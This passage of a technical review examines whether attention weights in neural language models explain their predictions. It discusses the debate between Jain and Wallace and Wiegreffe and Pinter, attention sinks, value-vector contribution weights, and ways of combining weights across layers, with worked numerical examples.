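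The main exception was the diabetes task, where the model had to identify from a discharge summary whether the patient had been diagnosed with diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words, when present, are very reliable signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply if the model gives them too little weight. The weights may therefore be informative when the evidence is in a handful of words, so their usefulness depends on the task as much as on attention.

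### Attention over clinical notes

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) applied the same tests to predictions a hospital might want, using two sets of records. The first came from intensive care patients, and the models predicted readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions each patient had. The second covered 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the models predicted readmission for complications, separately for hips and knees. The average patient's notes were between 2,600 and 3,900 tokens long.

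The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the attention weights and gradients. It has two figures where the paper reports patients with and without the outcome separately.

| Task | Word counts only | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Weights replaced after training | Tau |
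|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.37, 0.38 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33, 0.35 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38, 0.49 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24, 0.33 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Attention raised the AUC of the LSTM by 0.08 to 0.13, which is good evidence that it helps a model use relevant context in long records. (It only brought the LSTM level with logistic regression, a much simpler method that used nothing but word counts.)

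Even with the improvement, the weights did not explain the prediction. They agreed only modestly with gradients, and in most cases Jain and colleagues could change the weights considerably without changing the prediction.

Jain and colleagues also replaced the LSTM's attention weights with weights from a logistic regression, which gives every word a number for how strongly it counts for or against the outcome. They dropped the plus or minus sign, turned the numbers into weights with a softmax, and put them into the trained LSTM. The new weights often differed greatly from the old ones, yet the AUC fell by 0.05 at most. It rose for knee surgery, but that test set contained only 48 patients with complications, so a difference of 0.02 means little. LSTMs trained with these fixed weights from the start did about as well as those that learned their own.

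A hospital could therefore have two models that predict equally well but highlight different words in the same record. A doctor could not tell from their accuracy which set of highlights to believe, if either.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing but objected to what Jain and Wallace concluded from the altered weights.

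Their main complaint is that a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with its other parts, so the weights depend on the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights by hand, one text at a time, and never showed that a trained model could produce them. In the invented note, we can write down a weight of 0.79 for "risk", but a head that computed this weight might make terrible predictions for other patients.

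Such a search is also bound to succeed often, because many combinations of weights give the same prediction. In a two-way classification the prediction is a single number, while an average film review in their data has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. Even in the four-word note, three weights can vary freely and only one number has to match.

Finally, they argue that people offer attention weights as "an" explanation, and that the existence of another does not make this one false. They think demanding a single explanation makes sense if the goal is faithfulness but is irrelevant if the goal is plausibility, which they say should be tested by asking people.

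Wiegreffe and Pinter supported this with four experiments on six of the datasets. In the first, they forced the model to give every word the same weight. The "LSTM" columns in the table show the resulting F1 scores. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
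|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

On the last three datasets, equal weights did nearly as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the news articles and the sports posts from their other experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". As expected, changing the weights of a model that doesn't need them leaves its prediction unchanged. This weakens some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, but displaying such a model's weights could still mislead readers, since the colours would look as meaningful as those from a model that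 does need them.

The second experiment measured how much the weights vary between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier eight times from different random starting values. The weights were fairly stable on the film review sentences but varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there less remarkable. This variation could also count against attention as an explanation, because a doctor would see different words highlighted depending on the training run.

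Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimized

change in prediction − λ × divergence between the two sets of weights

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. This adversary is a real model that has to use the same learned parameters for every text, so it meets their own objection. It succeeded on all four remaining datasets. The average JSD from the original weights was above 0.4, predictions changed by an average of 0.014 to 0.036, and the F1 scores were as good as before. But for the same change in prediction, the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, which had therefore exaggerated the effect.

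In the last experiment, a simple model that processed each word without its neighbours had to use a fixed set of weights. The LSTM's weights helped this model more than equal weights did, and on three datasets they helped much more than the adversary's weights (right-hand columns of the table). For anemia, Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the adversary had few other words to choose from because a few words were so telling. They conclude that the learned weights capture something real about which words matter.

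That seems right, but it is about how useful the words are for the task. Attention weights can help a second model find useful words even if the first model's prediction did not depend on those words. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that attention finds relevant words than that it shows what the LSTM relied on.

### What survives on each side

Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights are not arbitrary, that overwriting them separately for each text makes them look easier to manipulate than they are, and that whether they explain a prediction depends on the dataset. They did not refute the finding that the weights agree only weakly with the effects of removing words, and they write that their own adversary "should provide pause" to anyone who looks to attention for the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction.

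The altered weights also prove less than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests. The model may have used "waste" to classify the film review even though it would have reached the same answer by attending to "was". Testing this requires removing "waste" or blocking its contribution. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out scores and Serrano and Smith's zeroed weights come closer to this test, and their results are stronger evidence against reading the weights as an explanation.

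Four years later, Jain and Wiegreffe gave a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), in which they agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer". The talk also included Jain's earlier response to the criticism, in which he accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

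Two later studies of mostly small models support the view that the answer depends on the model and the task. Tutek and Šnajder trained recurrent classifiers with an extra task, filling in masked words, which keeps each hidden state closer to its own word. On the hockey and baseball posts, switching to equal weights then lowered performance by 76 points instead of 10, and on most datasets it became harder to find altered weights that kept the prediction about the same. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method didn't produce different weights.

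The question is harder for transformers, which have many heads and layers. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, extended the idea of equal weights to BERT and two related transformers, which analyse text but do not write it. They replaced each head's weights with that head's average over many texts, so the weights no longer depended on the text being analysed. With a newly trained classifier on top, performance fell by only 8% on average across six tasks, and replacing the weights in half of the heads barely reduced performance. The better models lost more, which suggests that they relied more on weights tailored to each text. These models are years old and far weaker than current ones, so the 8% may well understate how much current models depend on attention.

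Jain and Wiegreffe no longer consider attention very useful for explaining single predictions, though they still think it is important for understanding how transformers work in general.

### Tests on models that write text

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights in generative models to test whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model keep track of earlier text. In four models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), they added a constant to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. A constant of 2 multiplies the token's exponential by about 7.4, but its weight rises by less because the softmax divides by the sum of all the tokens' exponentials, which also rises. At a distance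 of five tokens, the average weight on these function words rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smallest Llama 3.2 model, increases of 16% and 24%.

The models should have improved if more attention meant more influence and if function words help in the way the researchers supposed. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but this result is based on only two runs.

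These results are weaker than they look. Dangal and Shakya verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the shift may have been too small to matter. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation", and the only formula they give for it uses attention weights, so it is unclear how well the percentages measure prediction quality.

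Dangal and Shakya's other argument against attention is also doubtful. They measured how quickly attention fades with distance and how well each model could retrieve a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B scored 84% and the smaller Llama model scored 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what one would expect from how attention fades. But attention faded less in OPT-1.3B, so its better result is what one would expect if attention mattered. The comparison is weak evidence either way, since the two models differ in many other respects.

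There is also direct evidence that raising attention can change what a model does. According to *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), several methods make models follow instructions better by shifting attention towards the instructions in the prompt. However, the effect is not reliable. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tested one of these methods, PASTA, which reduces the attention that selected heads give to everything except the instructions, and found that at the recommended strength it worsened performance on a standard test of instruction following.

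These findings are compatible. Giving an instruction more weight can help because the instruction contains information that should change the answer, while a comma may contain little such information. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise treats the value vectors as a limit on what shifting attention can achieve.

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, compared attention weights with behaviour without altering the weights. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, and made the tool fail every time. After at least five failed attempts and a rise in the model's uncertainty, they inserted a message into the conversation. Some messages gave technical advice, others reassured the model and told it that it could stop, and one contained the words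 of a reassuring message in random order. The attention figures are the share of attention from the last 50 generated tokens that went to the message as a whole.

| Message | Words | Attention to message | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.30 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.43 | 36% |
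| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention, more than half of the total, but the model gave up exactly as often as it did with no message and made the same number of attempts. The same words in a sensible order received less attention but led the model to give up more than four times as often.

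Santana and Vico think attention went to the messages with the most surprising wording. Length is another possible reason, since a longer message has more tokens that can receive weight, and the longer of the four coherent messages received more attention. But length cannot explain the attention the scrambled message received, because it has the same words as the coherent version.

This is a clear but narrow case of high attention without a measurable effect on the chosen behaviour. It comes from a single small model, and the attention figures cover only the 36 tasks in which the researchers could compare all five messages. The model has 24 layers that use a variant of attention that needs less computation and 8 that use the standard kind. Santana and Vico measured the weights only in the last of the 8 standard layers and averaged them over its heads, so the scrambled message may have received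 much less attention elsewhere in the model.

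## Why a word can get a high weight and add little

How much a word adds to an attention head's output depends on its weight and on the length and direction of its value vector. A word with a short value vector, such as "Vaccinated" in the invented note, adds little even if its weight is high. If the vector points against the head's total output, the word cancels part of what the other words add.

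### From weights to contributions

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) corrected for length by multiplying each attention weight by the norm (length) of the value vector after the head's output matrix had expanded it to full size. They applied this norm-weighted attention to BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.

BERT's heads gave very high weights to separator tokens, which mark the end of a paragraph and have no meaning of their own. The value vectors of these tokens tended to be shorter where the weights were higher (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the tokens added little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, while its weights hardly depended on how common a word was.

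The correction also helped in translation. Kobayashi and colleagues extracted word alignments from a German-to-English transformer and compared them with a human reference. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norm-weighted attention. This shows that the corrected scores identify matching words more accurately, but not that they better identify what influenced the translation.

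Norm-weighted attention ignores direction, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone include in their contribution weights. Let a_j be the attention weight of word j, v_j its expanded value vector, and o the head's output:

o = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

To find how much of o comes from word j, they measure how far a_j v_j reaches in the direction of o, as a fraction of o's length:

contribution of j = (o · a_j v_j) / ‖o‖²

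The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contribution is therefore the attention weight times the relative norm times the cosine:

contribution of j = a_j × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v_j)

The contributions always sum to 1. The weighted vectors add up to o, so their dot products with o add up to o · o, which is ‖o‖².

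Here is an invented head with three words:

| Weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector | Relative norm | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 5.22 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.05) | 2.61 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The output is (0.38, 0.05). The first word gets 80% of the attention but accounts for only about a fifth of the output, while the second gets 15% and accounts for more than three quarters. Norm-weighted attention would score the words 0.08, 0.30 and 0.05. It also ranks the second word highest, but it gives the third word more than half the score of the first, although the third word's vector is almost at right angles to the output.

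If the first value vector were (−0.1, 0) instead, the output would be (0.22, 0.05) and the contributions would be about −0.35, 1.30 and 0.05. They still sum to 1, but the word with the highest weight now offsets part of what the other two add. Attention weights can't show this because they are never negative.

In the note about the vaccinated smoker, "Vaccinated" has an attention weight of 0.61 but a contribution weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.64 for "smoker" and 0.35 for "wheezing". Contribution weights treat the attention weights as fixed, so they don't measure the effect of deleting a word, which would shift its share of attention to the other words.

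The contributions also measure progress towards the head's output, which may not decide the prediction. If the later layers used only the second number in the table's example, only the third word would matter, despite its contribution of 0.02. The head's output is also only one addition to the residual stream. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended their analysis to the vector already there and to the rescaling that follows, and found that mixing between tokens matters less than the attention patterns suggest.

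### Masking tests

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using maths word problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. In every head, they scored each token by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. This is a version of the comprehensiveness test, where a large change is a good sign for the scores. They did the same to the lowest-scoring tokens as a version of the sufficiency test, where a small change is a good sign.

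On the maths problems, raw attention weights did worst and contribution weights did best, in all four models and at every removal rate. Norm-weighted attention came in between. Dividing it by the length of the layer's output helped slightly, and adding direction helped most. The order was almost the same on the web pages. Llama 3.1 8B also kept its accuracy on multiple-choice and yes/no questions for longer when tokens were removed based on contribution weights.

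These tests used the absolute size of each contribution, so they don't show whether the minus signs are informative. They also somewhat favour scores based on value vectors, because they remove value vectors rather than words.

In their main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also protected attention sinks from removal. They counted a token as a sink if its vector pointed in almost the same direction as the start-of-text marker's, with a cosine above 0.95. Without this protection, the models collapsed immediately when the tokens with the highest attention weights were removed, but declined more gradually when tokens were removed by contribution weight.

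If comprehensiveness were the only measure, attention would have won that comparison. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead count the collapse against attention, because sinks have no meaning. That is reasonable if the aim is to find informative words, but it means their result applies to ranking those words, not to finding everything the model needs in order to work. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the scores rated some sinks as unimportant, and removing low-scoring tokens damaged the model early.

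### How much attention sinks take

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, stresses that an attention sink must carry little information as well as get high attention. A drug name with a weight of 0.6 may simply be important. The first token is the most common sink, but punctuation marks and line breaks can be too.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model went to the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 99% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 97% in Mistral-7B gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. When the input was random tokens, the figure for Llama was still 91%.

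In Llama 3.1 8B, according to Cunningham and Muça Cirone, the first token's average attention weight is 0.71 and its contribution is 0.14. (Their table gives identical figures for a smaller Llama model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They had tried to save memory by letting Llama 2 attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, but perplexity rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens in the first positions, but their content mattered little.

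### Why sinks arise

Xiao and colleagues attribute the high weight on the first token to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is useful. The first token is a convenient place for the unneeded weight because every later position can attend to it. If its value vector is short, a head that puts most of its weight there adds almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues found a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start-of-text marker otherwise. In the example they show, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so a high weight on the marker adds little. They argue that heads that idle on the marker in this way keep a deep model from blending all its tokens together. When they removed the marker and changed "greatest" to "best" in a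 text, the change spread much further through the model than it did with the marker in place.

Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by training small models with different kinds of attention. When a sigmoid function turned each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, only 0.4% of heads had a sink on the first token. When they rescaled the same numbers to sum to 1, the share rose to 30%. In models with 1 billion parameters, replacing the softmax with the independent sigmoid lowered the share from 45% to 2.5%, and the models predicted text almost as well. This is strong evidence that the fixed total is a major cause of sinks.

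A second account starts from massive activations, which are entries in a token's vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how they produce sinks:

1. A few early feed-forward layers greatly amplify any token whose vector points in a particular direction.
2. The residual stream carries the huge values through the middle layers.
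3. Before each attention step, the model rescales the vector, which leaves a few large entries and makes the result nearly the same for every text.
4. The token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and heads can learn queries that match it.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the huge values appear in a single layer and sinks appear in the next one. Masking some of the entries most amplified by the rescaling weakened the sinks and slightly improved performance. For example, a further-trained Qwen3-4B improved from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

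This timing is good evidence about how sinks form in existing models, but a sink can form without massive activations. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73% of heads, and the massive activations disappeared. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since the softmax explains why a sink forms and massive activations are one way of producing it.

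Cunningham and Muça Cirone dispute a different part of the usual account, that sinks are passive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens (an average cosine of about −0.2), which point slightly the same way as each other (about 0.2). They argue that the sink cancels a misleading signal that would otherwise build up from many small weights on irrelevant words.

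If a is the sink's weight, they approximate the length of the head's output as

‖o‖² ≈ a²‖v_1‖² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)²κ²

where v_1 is the sink's value vector, κ is the typical length of the other tokens' combined vector and γ is the typical dot product between that vector and v_1. Suppose that v_1 is −0.1 along some direction and the other tokens average 0.4 along it, so γ is −0.04. At a weight of 0.8, the sink cancels the other tokens exactly and the output is zero. At a weight of 1, an output of length 0.1 remains. A passive sink would silence the head most completely at a weight of 1, but in the head they plot, the output was shortest at a lower weight, as the formula predicts.

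They also shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily, so the model relies on this vector even though it is short. However, the test removes the whole vector, and the harm may come from losing a constant that later layers depend on, whatever its direction. Gu and colleagues' models with a value vector fixed at zero predicted text as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that a sink doesn't have to oppose anything. Those models had only about 60 million parameters, though, so larger ones may benefit from active suppression. Of the explanations for why sinks arise, this one currently has the least evidence, but it may well describe what they do in Llama.

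### What sinks do to a heat map

Suppose the first token of a 500-token patient record receives an attention weight of 0.71. The other 499 tokens share the remaining 0.29, an average of about 0.0006 each. If the record is coloured by weight, with the darkest colour for the highest weight, the first token will be dark and the rest almost blank.

The problem is easy to notice when the first token is a start-of-text marker. Qwen3-4B has no such marker, as Shi and colleagues point out, so its massive activations fall on the first token of the input. If each woman's record starts with "Female" and nothing comes before the record in the input, that word may get the highest weight in all of those records. In the invented note, "Vaccinated" comes first, which in a real model would be reason enough to distrust its weight of 0.61.

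The usual remedy is to set the weights of known sinks to zero and divide the others by their total. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, did this for NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. For four African languages, between 83% and 91% of the attention to the source sentence went to punctuation, language tags and especially the end-of-sentence token. After filtering, the attention plots showed the diagonal band expected for two languages with similar word order, and differences between languages became visible.

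Filtering makes the remaining weights readable and lets one compare words within a head. Mutisya and Mugane checked the result mainly by judging whether the highlighted words made linguistic sense, which tests plausibility, and they ran no ablations. They also give conflicting figures for the share of the original attention that content words receive, 9% to 17% in one place and 30% to 35% in another.

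Filtering can also distort the picture, because it turns up the volume of idle heads. Take two invented heads:

| | Sink | smoker | wheezing | smoker, filtered | wheezing, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle head | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Active head | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.115 | 0.305 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before filtering, "wheezing" gets more than twice as much attention as "smoker". After filtering, the two words get equal attention, because the idle head counts as much as the active one. Mutisya and Mugane filter each head separately before averaging, so their method has this weakness. Averaging before filtering avoids it and gives 0.27 for "smoker" and 0.73 for "wheezing".

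Filtering also doesn't correct for value vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how much of the variation in contributions each factor explains in Llama 3.1 8B. Attention weights explained about 5% of it with the first token included and 45% without it. Attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83% when the first token was excluded. Removing the main sink is therefore a large improvement, but the remaining weights are still a poor guide to what each word adds.

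### Designs that change the picture

Some newer designs give heads another way to add nothing. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with a learned sink token at the start of every text. One such token was enough to keep perplexity stable on long texts, whereas ordinary models used several of the first tokens as sinks. They also tried a formula that adds 1 to the total by which the softmax divides:

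weight on position j = exp(score j) / (1 + sum of exp(score k) over all positions k)

If all four scores in the invented note were −5, an ordinary softmax would give each word 0.25. With this formula, the four weights would add up to only 0.03, so a heat map would correctly show that the head takes almost nothing from the text. A learned sink has the same advantage if the heat-map software doesn't rescale the text's weights to sum to 1. But in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the model with the extra 1 still relied partly on the first tokens.

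Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and adds a step after it. The model computes a gate for each number in the head's output, between 0 and 1, from the vector at the current position, and multiplies the output by it:

gated output = gate × (a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n)

In models with gated attention, a head can add little or nothing by closing its gate, whatever its attention weights are. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that gating lowered the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in one layer. Gating also improved performance. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use it.

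A heat map of a gated model looks much cleaner, but it can mislead in a new way, because a word with a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing if the head's gate is nearly closed. Calculating each word's contribution therefore requires first multiplying its value vector by the gate.

Sinks also persist in some new designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention method used in the MiniMax-M3 model. Each position attends to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, even in a context of a million tokens, yet nearly every position selects the same early block.

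## Combining weights across heads and layers

Colouring the words in a patient's record by attention requires combining the weights from all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B into a single number per word. Correcting each weight for its value vector still leaves separate scores from each head to combine.

Different heads can give high weights to entirely different words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that Rackers had kicked three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. A head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 gave high weights to words that seem unrelated to the answer.

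### What a position contains

After the first layer, the vector at a position also holds information from other words, so a weight on the position of "wheezing" is not simply a weight on the word "wheezing". Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They used gradients to estimate how strongly each vector responds to a small change in each input word, and expressed the results as shares of the total. A word's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the position's own word in 30% of cases.

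The positions still kept much of their identity. A simple learned mapping could recover the original word from the last layer's vectors 93% of the time, and most of the added information came from nearby words. A high weight on a position may therefore point to roughly the right part of a record even when it points to the wrong word.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that different weights in a single head can often produce the same output. Suppose a head has value vectors of 128 numbers and processes a record of 500 tokens. At most 128 of the 500 vectors can be linearly independent, and the weights must still add up to 1, so one can shift weight between positions in at least 500 − 128 − 1 = 371 independent ways without changing the head's output. They suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect and displaying the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT, this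 removed the peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers. As in the dispute over altered weights, the proof doesn't show that the trained model would ever produce the alternatives.

### Four common recipes

An invented two-layer model and a three-word record, "smoker wheezing risk", are enough to compare the usual ways of combining weights. The model makes its prediction at "risk". The table gives each layer's weights, averaged over its heads.

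| Layer and position | Weight on smoker | Weight on wheezing | Weight on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, smoker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, wheezing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, risk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, risk | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The simplest method is to average the weights at "risk" over all heads and layers, which gives 0.1 for "smoker", 0.5 for "wheezing" and 0.4 for "risk". This assumes that every head matters equally and that each position represents its own word in every layer. Brunner and colleagues object to the second assumption because the same position may hold a different mixture of information from the input words in each layer.

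Attention sinks distort the average further. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the first token's weight in Llama 2 7B is low in the initial layers and jumps at around layer 2. If the first token in a 32-layer model got a weight of 0.05 in each of two early layers and 0.80 in each of the other 30, the two early layers would supply 24% of the weight on all other tokens (1.9 of 7.9 units), although they are only 6% of the layers. Their share would be this large only because the later heads are mostly idle, with most of their weight on the first token.

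Another method uses only the last layer's weights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* does this for the attention baseline in its comparison of attribution methods. In the example, "smoker" gets 0 and "wheezing" gets 0.8, even though layer 1 had already copied information from "smoker" to both of the other positions. Using this method means assuming that the decisive information arrives in the last layer, from positions that still represent their own words.

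Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that trace the weights back to the input. The first, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves along a connection. It also allows for the residual stream, through which each position keeps what it already had:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here W is the table of a layer's averaged weights, and I is the identity matrix, which has 1 where a position meets itself and 0 elsewhere. Each position therefore keeps half of its own content and takes the other half according to the attention weights. In the example, the rows become:

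- layer 1, smoker: (1, 0, 0)
- layer 1, wheezing: (0.4, 0.6, 0)
- layer 1, risk: (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)
- layer 2, risk: (0, 0.4, 0.6)

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. For "risk", this means taking each layer 1 row in the proportion given by the layer 2 row:

0 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.22, 0.30, 0.48)

"Smoker" now gets 0.22. Of this, 0.16 travelled through "wheezing", and 0.06 went straight to "risk" in layer 1 and stayed there.

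The second method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each input word to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The route from "smoker" through "wheezing" has two pipes of capacity 0.4, so it carries 0.4, whereas rollout multiplies them to get 0.16. The direct route carries 0.1, for a total of 0.5. In deeper models, different routes can share a pipe, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

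| Recipe | smoker | wheezing | risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both layers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Last layer only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Rollout without the residual stream | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Attention flow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The flow scores don't add up to 1 because the method calculates each word's maximum separately.

Depending on how the same weights are combined, "smoker" can be anything from irrelevant to the most important word in the record. The rollout rows differ only in how much of its own information each position is assumed to keep. The factor of 0.5 is a convention rather than a measurement, and it may often be too low, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that tokens mix less than the weights suggest. Rollout and flow also ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and both start from an average over heads, at least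 in the version that Abnar and Zuidema tested.

### How well the recipes work

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because "key" is singular. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores calculated up to each layer, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

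| Scores | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow both did far better than raw attention from the last layer, but raw attention from the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, did about as well as either. For a version of DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema could compare the methods only with gradients. All three correlated poorly with the gradients, at 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

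*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes these experiments for comparing the two methods only with raw attention, and for using no benchmark that defines relevance independently of the model. The first criticism is fair, but the second matters less because a test of faithfulness has to depend on the model. The same paper left attention flow out of its experiments because it was too slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text can multiply the computation by 16 for flow, compared with 4 for rollout.

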